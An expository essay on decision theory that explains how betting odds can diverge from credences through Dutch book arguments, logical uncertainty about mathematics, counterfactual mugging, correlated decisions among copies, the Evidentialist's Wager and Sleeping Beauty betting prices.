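# When probabilities and betting odds come apart: extreme stakes, correlated decisions and uncertainty about mathematics

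## Probability as betting odds, and the assumptions behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Most versions use two numbers for each possible outcome, one for how likely the agent thinks it is and one for how much the agent wants it. The first is called a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences can't be observed directly, so since the 1920s philosophers and statisticians have usually inferred them from the betting odds an agent would accept. This works well enough for rain and horse races, but less well for bets about mathematics, for enormous stakes, and for agents whose choices match those of many others.

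Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a mathematical statement it has no time to prove. If it is betting alone and for a few dollars, it should risk up to $9 to win $1, which means accepting odds of up to 9 to 1. Now suppose that many other agents reason exactly as it does and will make the same bet, and that twice as many of them face the bet if the statement is true as if it is false. If the agent cares about everyone's winnings, it now breaks even at 18 to 1, although it is still only 90% sure. If instead the stake is everything the agent values, it may well refuse at 9 to 1, and perhaps at any odds. In both cases, if the statement is true, the agent has given a 10% probability to a situation that could never have existed.

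### Reading a credence off a price

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard form of a bet, which comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. A buyer pays qS for a ticket that is worth S if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. S is the stake, and q, the betting quotient, is the price as a fraction of the stake. The buyer gains S − qS if the statement is true and loses qS if it is false.

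Suppose the ticket pays $10 and the agent has credence 0.9 in the statement. At a price of $8, the agent stands to gain $2 or lose $8. Weighting each result by its credence and adding gives an expected value of 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $8 = $1, so the agent should take the bet. At $9.50 the expected value is −$0.50, so the agent should refuse. At $9 it is zero and the agent is indifferent. The odds at that price, $9 risked to win $1, are the agent's betting odds. When outcomes matter in ways that money does not capture, decision theorists replace dollars with utility, a number for how much the agent values the outcome. The sum is then the act's expected utility, and the usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

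De Finetti identified credences with betting prices. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is also drawn to the idea that bets are all there is to probability. On his account even anticipation is a bet, since a person who anticipates an event has wagered time on thinking through its consequences, and loses the wager if surprised. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), want a much weaker link, a norm on which an agent with a given credence may, other things being equal, take bets at the matching odds. If a credence is a price, then the agent in the example above became more confident when the crowd of fellow bettors arrived. Under the weaker link, its confidence stayed the same and its reasons for betting changed.

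### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is also based on bets. Under those laws, no credence is below 0 and logical truths have credence 1. Credences are also additive, which means that if two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

Suppose an agent violates the laws of probability by having credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will not. The agent then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookie sells it both tickets, the agent spends $1.10 and gets back $1, losing 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. It is a theorem that anyone whose prices violate the laws of probability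 is open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the laws are not open to one. Hájek stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs both results, because obeying the laws would be no protection if everyone were exposed to sure losses.

The bookie in a Dutch book argument chooses bets using the agent's own odds and knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't. Armendt includes this condition in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993). Bradley and Leitgeb impose it too, because losing to a bookie who uses extra information is no sign of irrationality. For example, a rational agent could lose money to someone who has already seen the result of a race.

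Hájek thinks the condition is strictly unnecessary. A bookie who knows that it will rain can take the agent's money, but could not have guaranteed the same loss if it had stayed dry, so the bookie's inside knowledge does not amount to a Dutch book. This seems right for the weather, and it makes the dispute look small. But the argument requires that things could have turned out differently, which is not true of a bet on a theorem.

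An obvious objection to the argument is that the agent can decline to bet. Most people never meet a bookie of this kind, and the Stanford entry accepts that the threat of actual losses cannot establish the conclusion. The argument still shows a defect in the agent's own evaluations, because the agent judges each ticket fair but can work out from those same judgments that the two together must lose money. However, this defect arises from credences combined with a rule for valuing bets, and an agent might have the credences without the rule.

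### When the odds reveal the credence

Even if an agent's credences are in perfect order, its prices reveal them only under certain assumptions:

- a unit of the payoff is worth the same to the agent whether the statement is true or false;
- the choice affects this bet and nothing else;
- value grows in proportion to the payoff;
- somebody can eventually settle the bet.

A line of algebra shows how much hangs on the sameness of the payoff. Let c be the agent's credence. Let a dollar be worth v₁ to the agent if the statement is true and v₀ if it is false. An agent that risks L dollars to win W dollars breaks even when c × W × v₁ = (1 − c) × L × v₀, and so its betting odds are

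L / W = c / (1 − c) × v₁ / v₀.

The odds match the credence only if v₁ and v₀ are equal. Someone who sees only the odds cannot tell how much of them comes from belief and how much from value.

Matolcsi uses hyperinflation as an example. To find out whether a person thinks hyperinflation in the next ten years is more than about 10% likely, one might offer a choice between $1 if it does not happen and $10 if it does. If money kept its value, the person would be indifferent at a credence of one in eleven. But if hyperinflation raises prices a hundredfold, the $10 will buy only what ten cents buys today, and the person would have to be about 91% sure of hyperinflation to be indifferent. A preference for the $1 is therefore compatible with almost any view about inflation.

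Frank Ramsey, who started the betting approach in the 1920s, looked for statements whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much the agent values anything else. He called them ethically neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows how to use such a statement, p, to identify a credence of one half. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but does not mind whether it gets A if p is true and B otherwise, or B if p is true and A otherwise. With b for its credence in p and u for utility, indifference means that b·u(A) + (1 − b)·u(B) = b·u(B) + (1 − b)·u(A). Since u(A) and u(B) differ, b must be one half. This step fails if A is worth more when p is true than when it is false, because the terms no longer cancel. For example, a statement that there will be hyperinflation is not ethically neutral when the prizes are in cash, because hyperinflation would make them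 worth much less.

Matolcsi first tries chocolate as a better prize, which an agent eats either if the event happens or if a random number generator gives a number below some threshold. Matolcsi then settles on a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth, which is worth the same whether or not the event happens. If the agent is indifferent between a planet that appears if there is hyperinflation and one that appears with a 10% chance from the generator, its credence in hyperinflation is 10%.

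This repair works well for ordinary questions but, as Matolcsi himself says, fails for some extraordinary ones. If we are betting on whether we live in a computer simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. If we are betting on how many alien civilizations there are, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of them. He concludes that no kind of bet cleanly defines probability in full generality, and for the strange questions he would rather ask which exact bet is on offer. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, make a related point about axiom systems meant to derive a unique probability from an agent's preferences. The probability is unique only relative to a choice of which prizes count as constant in value, and a different choice can yield a different probability from the same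 preferences.

The assumption that the choice affects only this bet also fails in everyday cases. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him to bet on politics. Betting on Labour would put her in a bad mood, so he would lose a bet that her mood is good. In a case from Bradley and Leitgeb, the size of the bet depends on how a fair coin landed. A bookie offers an even bet that it came up heads. If it came up tails, the money is real. If it came up heads, someone has swapped all the notes for perfect forgeries, and neither party can tell. The agent has no evidence about how the coin landed, so its credence in heads should stay at one half. It should still refuse the bet at any odds, because it can lose real money but can win only forgeries, which makes v₁ zero in the formula above.

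They use the case to attack a well-known argument about Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? If a bookie offers her a bet on heads every time she wakes, she places a winning bet once or a losing bet twice, so her break-even odds are 1 to 2, which corresponds to a credence of one third. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that this must also be her credence, because otherwise a bookie who knows no more than she does can offer her bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose she takes an even £15 bet on tails on Sunday and an even £10 bet on heads at each waking. She ends up £5 down whether the coin lands heads (she loses £15 and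 wins £10) or tails (she wins £15 and loses £10 twice).

Bradley and Leitgeb accept the arithmetic but deny that anything about belief follows from it. The Tuesday bet exists only if it is a losing one, which is enough by itself to change the price. A defender of one third can still look for another reason to lower the credence, but cannot infer it directly from the odds. Changing the prize does not help much either. Matolcsi works through the case with chocolate as the prize, and the implied probability then depends, strangely, on whether eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it, is twice as good as eating it once. If it is, the implied probability is one third. If the second chocolate adds nothing, it is about 0.382.

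The assumption that fails most often in everyday life is that the value of a payoff is proportional to its size. The Stanford entry describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because he could then have to walk home. This is a problem for the Dutch book argument, which assumes that bets he considers fair separately are also fair together. De Finetti wanted to keep the stakes small to avoid such effects, but Ramsey had already noticed that people do not bother with trivial amounts. Perhaps value is proportional to money for some range of stakes in between. Paying out in utility instead of money would remove the distortion by definition. But Hájek explains that theorists usually define utility through a theorem that derives both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences, which leaves little need for the Dutch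 book argument.

Finally, betting odds reflect probability only if someone can settle the bet. A ticket on a statement that no one will ever verify is worth little, however likely the statement is to be true. For example, a ticket that pays when a conjecture is proved pays nothing until then, so its price depends partly on how likely mathematicians are to find a proof, and how soon.

### Credence 1 for every theorem

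Treating probabilities as betting odds causes problems for mathematical statements even when someone will settle the bet tomorrow and every dollar is worth the same to the bettor. The laws of probability require credence 1 in logical truths, and theorists state this requirement in forms that range from covering only the tautologies of elementary logic to covering every necessary truth, including all of mathematics. An agent that satisfied the strongest form would be logically omniscient: it would already be certain of every theorem and certain that every refutable statement is false.

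No actual agent is logically omniscient. The agent in the opening example has credence 0.9 in the statement because of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that mathematics already settles. If the statement is true, a bookie can pay the agent 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1, and the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. Taken literally, the Dutch book argument implies that the agent is irrational, even though it has only failed to finish a calculation. Hájek explicitly describes this kind of rationality as an ideal for logically omniscient agents, not for human beings. Even as an ideal it is demanding, since no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

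It is unclear how to apply the condition on the bookie to bets about mathematics. A bookie who has computed a distant digit of pi knows something the agent does not, so one may want to excuse the agent, as one would if the bookie had seen the end of the race. Yet the bookie's profit is guaranteed in every possible circumstance, which was supposed to be what distinguishes a real Dutch book. It seems better to excuse the agent, but then "guaranteed" has to mean something like "guaranteed as far as the agent could work out", which the classical theorem does not define.

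The Stanford entry also describes a case where betting odds and credence differ without other bettors or an unusual prize. An agent must post a price on a statement that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without any idea which, and an opponent then chooses which side of the bet to take. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes the agent to a certain loss, while a price of exactly 0 or 1 may turn out to be correct and cost nothing. The agent therefore has some reason to post an extreme price, even though the reasonable credence, given what it knows, is still one half.

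An agent can have sensible credences in unproved mathematics without being logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including open conjectures and the outputs of long computations, and refines those probabilities over time. How the agent should act on its credences is a separate question. In ordinary probability theory, the credence in A given B is the credence in both divided by the credence in B, which is undefined when B has credence 0. A logically omniscient agent gives credence 0 to any theorem being false, so it has no defined credences about what would follow if one were. An agent with credence 0.9 in a theorem gives credence 0.1 to its being false, so it does have such credences, and it uses them whenever it calculates what it would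 lose if the theorem were false.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

To choose, an agent needs a rule for combining its credences and utilities, and decision theorists disagree about the rule. The thought experiment counterfactual mugging illustrates much of the disagreement. A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent, who knows all of this, must decide whether to pay.

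Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Such an agent refuses to pay, because paying now would lose it $100 and could not change a toss that has already happened.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that act. EDT takes into account what an act is evidence for as well as what it causes, which matters when other agents reason in similar ways. It makes no difference here, because the agent has already seen tails and paying is not evidence that it will receive any money. An agent that follows EDT therefore also refuses to pay.

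Both refusals rely on updating, which means replacing prior credences with credences conditional on what one has observed or proved. The agent's credence in heads was one half before the toss and is 0 afterwards, so the $10,000 now adds nothing to the expected payoff.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The two policies that matter here differ in whether the agent pays when it sees tails.

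Updateless choice means choosing the policy that is best by one's prior credences and keeping to it whatever one later learns. Before the toss, the policy of paying $100 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so an updateless agent pays even after the coin lands tails.

Few people dispute that an agent able to commit to paying before the toss should do so. People disagree about an agent that first considers the question after the coin has landed. The argument for refusing is that the agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way, and it knows that didn't happen. The argument for paying is that agents disposed to pay do better on average across both possible outcomes, and the predictor responds to that disposition whether or not the agent made a promise.

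The updateless agent knows how the coin landed. If offered a side bet after seeing tails, it will back tails at any odds, because "on seeing tails, bet on tails" is also the best policy by its prior credences. It acts differently from an updating agent only when an action in one case changes the payoff in the other. With an ordinary coin, the agent pays $100 for the sake of a case that could have happened, the one in which the $10,000 is on offer. If the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of the coin, that case was never possible.

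## When one choice settles many outcomes at once

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor's forecast always matches the agent's choice. The two are logically correlated decisions, which agree because they come from the same or similar reasoning, not because one causes the other. Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), points out that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choose it. Two children who do the division in different cities will both get 39 without communicating.

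A choice and an outcome can also be correlated because they share a cause. Oesterheld discusses a thought experiment about a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum itself helps a little. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is a sign of the gene, but the gene leads people to chew by giving them a taste for gum, so someone who decides by studying the figures learns little from their decision about whether they have the gene.

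### Degrees of logical correlation

In Oesterheld's main example, a donation game, twenty people each answer C or D by letter without consulting one another. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and answering D gives the participant $5. Everyone cares only about their own money. Each participant gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do, but if all twenty answer C they get $38 each, and if all answer D they get $5 each.

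Suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of the chooser in identical surroundings, and chance plays no part in their decisions. Then the only possible results are $38 each and $5 each, and Oesterheld concludes that the chooser should answer C. Under CDT the chooser should still answer D, because answering C does not cause anyone else to do so. But if the copying were going to happen tonight, even a follower of CDT would want to commit to C today, because the commitment would affect what every copy does tomorrow.

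We can call a choice a "universal decision" if every agent correlated with the chooser in effect makes it at once, though the term is not standard. Under EDT, a universal decision matters because the chooser's choice is evidence about all the other agents' choices, while under CDT it matters only if the chooser acts early enough to influence them.

Copies with different observations need not act alike. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which a player and an exact copy each pick heads or tails. In the first they win by matching, so they always win. In the second they win by differing, and reasoning can't help them because they will both reach the same choice. They can each toss a coin for an even chance of winning, unless identical surroundings give them identical tosses, in which case they always lose. A commenter on the post suggests that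 if the players can see that one is number 1 and the other is number 2, they can act differently while following the same policy, in which number 1 picks heads and number 2 picks tails.

Observations can also weaken a correlation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who tells every participant in the donation game, on excellent evidence, that almost all of the others will answer D. A participant who hears this learns very little more about the others from their own answer, so they may as well take the $5. Nearly everyone therefore answers D, and the forecast comes true. Before hearing the forecast, a participant has reason to commit to answering C whatever the postal worker says. The same reasoning favors paying in counterfactual mugging.

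Most agents that resemble the chooser reason similarly but are not copies. If they differ only in a childhood memory or in the font of the letter they received, the correlation should stay strong, because these differences don't affect their reasoning. The correlation weakens as the differences start to affect it. Let δ be the amount by which answering C raises the probability that each other participant does so. A participant gives up $5 and gains an expected 19 × $2 × δ, so answering C is worthwhile if δ is greater than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Oesterheld doubts that correlations among people on Earth are often strong enough for this kind of reasoning to matter. He is more interested in a very large universe, where weak correlations may be enough. If his cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion distant agents cooperates by one percentage point, he can expect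 10 million more of them to do so.

The correlation extends only to agents who respond to the same reasons. Someone who answers C because of an argument about correlated choices learns nothing about how people who reject that argument will answer. A participant called Dennis also cannot expect everyone to settle on the rule "answer C unless your name is Dennis", because the same reasoning would lead a participant called Dana to make the exception for Dana.

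If a predictor's model of an agent usually predicts the agent's choice correctly, say 99% of the time, then the choice is strong evidence of what the predictor has already done. This is true even if the model is much cruder than a copy of the agent and the predictor's goals are quite different from the agent's.

### Who belongs to the correlated group

There is no accepted method for deciding which agents are correlated with a given chooser. Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple one, and that the answer will have to come from a general theory of how agents should reason and choose in a world they are part of. He compares the problem to finding the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics, which is the general rule the person is following. He thinks, though, that the question about correlations probably has a correct answer, even if it depends on prior credences.

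One reason for doubt is that many beliefs about correlation can never be tested. Suppose an agent believes that a similar reasoner will bet if the agent does, and then the agent refuses to bet. No observation can now show whether the similar reasoner would have bet if the agent's own reasoning had led it to bet. Two agents could agree about every theorem they have checked and still disagree about how closely their choices are linked. Evidence about the agents themselves may help. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that if potentially correlated agents can gather evidence that makes their estimates converge, followers of EDT will seek it in a fairly commonsense way. This argument does not cover cases where their estimates would not converge.

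Oesterheld is skeptical that we are correlated only with near-perfect copies of ourselves, a small group whose members mostly share our values. He argues that agents with very different values and ways of forming beliefs could still use the same decision theory. This makes a larger group plausible, but two agents who share a decision theory might still choose differently in a particular case.

### When a shared choice puts everything at risk

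A universal decision can be trivial, as when a million copies of an agent all choose tea. A universal bet puts nearly everything the chooser values at risk only if many correlated agents exist, the chooser values outcomes impartially (counting another agent's loss as much as their own), and the bets all depend on the same fact.

Unless many other agents' choices are correlated with its own, an agent is responsible for only a few stakes, however much it cares about strangers. In Treutlein's model (*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, 2023), an agent's expected utility is the value it produces for itself plus n − 1 times the value it expects from each of the others, where n is the number of agents. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. If the others' choices are correlated with the agent's own, its main reason for choosing an option is therefore what that choice indicates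 about theirs.

The other agents' losses matter only to an agent with impartial values. In a bet on a theorem, each agent keeps its own winnings, so an agent that cares only about its own money loses no more when a million copies go bankrupt alongside it than when it bets alone. In the donation game, the other participants' choices matter even to a selfish person, because they directly affect the chooser's own payout.

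Impartiality may not be enough either. Treutlein assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each of the others. He notes that this is true for total utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, but not for utilitarians who care about average well-being across the universe. The assumption also fails for an agent that thinks each additional life saved matters less than the one before, so that saving a thousand times as many lives is less than a thousand times as important.

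The following example, which is not from the literature, shows the effect of removing the shared fact. Suppose N correlated agents each have one unit of wealth and stake it all, double or nothing, on a statement in which they have credence p = 0.9. A winner ends up with 2 units and a loser with none, a gap of s = 2. Each agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units. The variance, the average squared distance from that expected result, is p(1 − p)s² = 0.36.

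If each agent bets on a separate coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the variances add up, so the variance of the total is N·p(1 − p)·s². The standard deviation is the square root of that, so it grows only with the square root of N, while the expected total grows with N. The average return per agent therefore settles near 1.8 as N increases.

If they all bet on the same theorem, they either all win or all lose. The total is N times one agent's result, so its variance is N²·p(1 − p)·s². The average return is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, however many agents there are. For 10,000 agents, the two cases compare as follows.

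| | Separate coins | One theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 18,000 units | 18,000 units |
| Standard deviation of the total | 60 units | 6,000 units |
| Probability that everyone loses | 0.1 to the power of 10,000 | 0.1 |

Each agent's own prospects are the same in both columns. If its utility is proportional to the total, the columns are equally good and it should bet in both, because betting gives an expected total of 18,000 units and refusing leaves 10,000. But if it thinks losing everything would be more than nine times as bad as doubling everything would be good, it should refuse to bet on the theorem, because a 10% chance of the loss outweighs a 90% chance of the gain. It can still bet on the coins, where the total will almost certainly be close to 18,000.

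Many cases are somewhere in between. Copies that bet on different theorems no longer depend on a single fact, but if they all arrived at their credence of 0.9 by the same faulty method, they will tend to lose together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results, from 0 for separate coins to 1 for a single theorem. The variance of the total is then

N·p(1 − p)·s² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the total return for 10,000 agents from 60 units to about 600. Adding more agents does not eliminate the risk, because the standard deviation of the average return never falls below 0.06.

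The agents may be able to protect some of their wealth if they can act differently from one another or stake only part of what they have. Copies that can see their own numbers could all follow the rule "bet unless your number ends in 0", which keeps a tenth of their combined wealth safe even if the theorem is false. Copies that cannot tell themselves apart could each stake 90% of their wealth, which protects the same share. Kelly betting, a rule for choosing how much to stake, also has agents hold something back. If the copies can only stake everything or nothing, have the same observations and have no independent source of randomness, they must all bet or all refuse.

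### The Evidentialist's Wager

So far the chooser has taken its correlation with other agents into account, which a follower of CDT would call a mistake. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that even someone who thinks CDT is probably right should usually act as EDT advises, if they are altruistic and there are enough correlated agents.

The main example, Moral Newcomb, is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains either ten doses or none. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor put ten doses in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

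Under CDT the agent should take both boxes, because the contents of box B are already fixed and box A adds a dose either way. Under EDT the agent should take only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential expected value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives for taking only box B and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives for taking both. Taking only box B is therefore better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT.

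The first premise of the Wager is that nobody should be certain of CDT. MacAskill and colleagues point to continuing disagreement among informed people. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favored taking one. This disagreement is a good reason to give EDT some credence, though it does not determine how much.

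The second premise is that correlated agents raise the stakes under EDT but don't change them under CDT. If many similar agents face similar boxes, taking one box is evidence that the others will too and that more people will be cured. The choice doesn't cause the others to take one box, so under CDT it still concerns a single dose.

Suppose the agent has only 1% credence in EDT and weighs each theory's stakes by its credence in that theory. Without correlated agents, EDT contributes 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favor of taking one box, and CDT contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives in favor of taking two. For the two to balance, EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as high, which would require the equivalent of 10.25 other perfectly correlated agents. If the agent's choice raises each other agent's probability of taking one box by only 1%, each adds a hundredth as much, so 1,025 are needed.

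For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Only a tiny fraction of these people would need to face a similar problem and reason similarly. The figures do not show that so many correlated agents exist, and MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people will disagree about this.

Moral Newcomb lacks the shared fact that made the theorem bet so risky. If each agent faces its own predictor and the predictors err independently, the average number of lives saved will stabilize as the number of agents grows, as it did with the separate coins. The agents do share uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Presumably the correct theory could not have been different, so an agent with 1% credence in EDT may be giving weight to a theory that could never have been true.

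The third premise is that an agent unsure which theory is correct should hedge by giving weight to what is at stake under each. MacAskill and colleagues support this with pairs of cases. In one case, box B might contain a million doses of the cure and the other box contains a stick of gum. Taking both boxes seems reckless, even to someone who leans toward CDT, because they could gain only the gum. If instead a million lives are at stake under CDT and only the gum under EDT, it seems reckless not to take both. An agent that followed only the correct theory would ignore this difference in stakes.

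They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. Someone about to make the choice in Moral Newcomb should surely buy it. Yet under either theory, buying the book and then choosing correctly is $5 worse than choosing correctly straight away. The book is worth buying only if a rational agent should, in some sense, take its own uncertainty about decision theory into account.

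These cases make hedging attractive but don't show how to do it. To combine the recommendations of EDT and CDT, an agent needs a further decision theory, and it may be uncertain about that one too, and so on without end. One view at the next level is that an agent should follow whichever theory it has most credence in, which rules out hedging. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume in their paper that it has a solution, so their conclusion depends on hedging being rational.

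### Comparing stakes between theories

Saying that the stakes are higher under EDT also requires a common scale for the two theories. In ethics, it is hard to compare how much a death matters under a consequentialist theory with how much breaking a rule matters under a duty-based one. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is easier here, because EDT and CDT are theories of how an agent should pursue what it values, not of what it should value. Both rank acts by expected utility and differ only in the probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, and CDT uses the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent performed the act. The values can be the same in both calculations, so a life saved can count equally under either theory.

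A critic might say that this choice of scale favors EDT from the start. Total and average utilitarianism raise a similar problem. If helping the only person in a world matters equally on both views, then giving everyone the same benefit in a world of n people matters n times as much on the total view as on the average view. Anyone who hedged between the two would nearly always follow the total view, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that scale.

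MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favor CDT. Suppose box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity and box B holds either $20,000 or nothing. An evil twin, who always makes the same choice as the agent, faces boxes with half as much money and will give it to an organization that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. With a 99% reliable predictor, the stakes under EDT would be $9,600 without the twin, but the twin cancels half of this and leaves $4,800. Under CDT they remain $10,000. The scale therefore does not guarantee that EDT wins, but MacAskill and colleagues think cases like this are rare, so EDT will still dominate in practice. Whether this is objectionable depends on their claims about which other agents exist, which the choice of scale cannot settle.

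The argument is limited because it relies on altruism. If the agent wants only the doses in its own boxes, correlated agents don't change the stakes, which remain at 8.8 to 1. It should then take one box only if its credence in EDT is above 1/9.8, or about 10%. For an impartial agent, a much smaller credence can be enough.

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of the agent. This makes the comparison harder, because ten doses for each of infinitely many agents and one dose for each both add up to an infinite total. MacAskill and colleagues consider a principle that compares expected value inside larger and larger regions around the agent. If correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every sufficiently large region, taking one box has the higher expected value once the regions are large enough, for any credence in EDT above zero. But the principle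 can rank two worlds differently even when they contain the same people at the same levels of welfare and differ only in where those people are. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that people who don't want to leave many infinite worlds incomparable will probably accept a view that supports the Wager.

### Agents that choose the opposite

Some agents might tend to take two boxes when the chooser takes one. If there were as many of these anti-correlated agents as correlated ones, their effects would cancel and the chooser would have only its own boxes to consider. Evil twins, which make the same choice as the chooser but want the opposite outcome, could also cancel the effect.

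MacAskill and colleagues give two replies. The first is that, by induction, a chooser should expect more agents to choose as it does than to choose the opposite, unless it has reason to think it is special. The second is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the correlated and anti-correlated agents cancelled out exactly. If anti-correlated agents far outnumber correlated ones, the stakes under EDT are still high, but they favor taking both boxes.

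The second reply does not work for an agent that has no idea which group is larger. Suppose it gives 50% credence to a surplus of a million correlated agents and 50% to a surplus of a million anti-correlated ones. It can be certain that the numbers are unequal, yet the expected surplus is zero, and EDT uses the agent's credences rather than the actual numbers. The Wager therefore requires some reason to expect more agents of one kind than the other.

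Oesterheld offers some reasons to expect positive correlations between agents' choices to be more common than negative ones. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. It is also hard to see why evolution would often produce agents that reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion. Finally, there is a mathematical limit on how far agents can disagree, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

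The limit becomes tighter as the group grows. If each agent's decision is written as 1 for cooperating and 0 for refusing, its variance is at most 1/4. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances, which measure how far two decisions vary together, for all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Since a variance cannot be negative, the average covariance must be at least −1/(4(n − 1)), but it can be as high as 1/4. An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to at least −1/4 and can reach (n − 1)/4.

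This does not show that positive correlations are more common, and Oesterheld is unsure whether an argument from the limit works. A particular agent might be unusual, and the limit does not apply to evil twins, whose decisions are positively correlated with the agent's own. Evil twins require a separate argument about values, perhaps that evolved creatures mostly want diseases cured.

Even a small lean can be enough. If the agent in the example above shifts to 51% and 49%, the expected surplus is 20,000 correlated agents, and the Wager requires only slightly more than ten at 1% credence in EDT. But the same shift in the other direction would favor taking both boxes, and probably no one can estimate the balance of distant agents to within one percentage point.

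## How correlated copies distort the odds: the calculator bet

In the Evidentialist's Wager, correlated agents raise the stakes of a choice, but their number does not depend on the fact the agent is betting on. If more copies face a bet when a statement is true than when it is false, this difference also affects the odds. Sleeping Beauty is the simplest case, because the coin determines whether she makes the choice once or twice.

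### Beauty's price for a ticket on heads

If Beauty can bet on heads every time she wakes, her betting price is one third, because she places the losing bet twice when the coin lands tails.

If the researchers settle only one bet per experiment, however often Beauty wakes, her break-even price is one half. *Beauty and the Bets* argues that this doesn't mean she should change her credence when she learns how the researchers will pay her. It holds that "halfers", who answer one half, and "thirders", who answer one third, can both work out the right odds for either payment scheme.

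The price of 0.382 for chocolate, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, comes from a choice that Beauty makes at each waking, between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a fresh random number falls below p. If a second, forgotten chocolate adds nothing, she cares only about the probability of eating at least one. Betting on heads makes this probability one half. With the random number it is p if the coin landed heads and 1 − (1 − p)² if it landed tails, because she gets two tries. She is indifferent when

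½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½.

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, her price is between 0.333 and 0.382. A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects that probability is supposed to leave out utilities so that agents can use it whatever they value. The objection seems fair here, because 0.382 combines a belief about a coin with an opinion about forgotten experiences.

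Beauty can work out all these prices on Sunday. If she works them out after waking, her answer depends on both her credence and her decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* gives the example of a ticket that costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. If the coin landed heads, she gains $60. If it landed tails, a follower of CDT counts only the $40 she loses today, but a follower of EDT counts $80, because she assumes she makes the same choice at the other waking. With a credence of one half in heads, the ticket is worth +$10 to her under CDT and −$10 under EDT.

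The same arithmetic gives the most she would pay for the ticket in each case:

| Credence in heads | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $50 | $33.33 |
| 1/3 | $33.33 | $20 |

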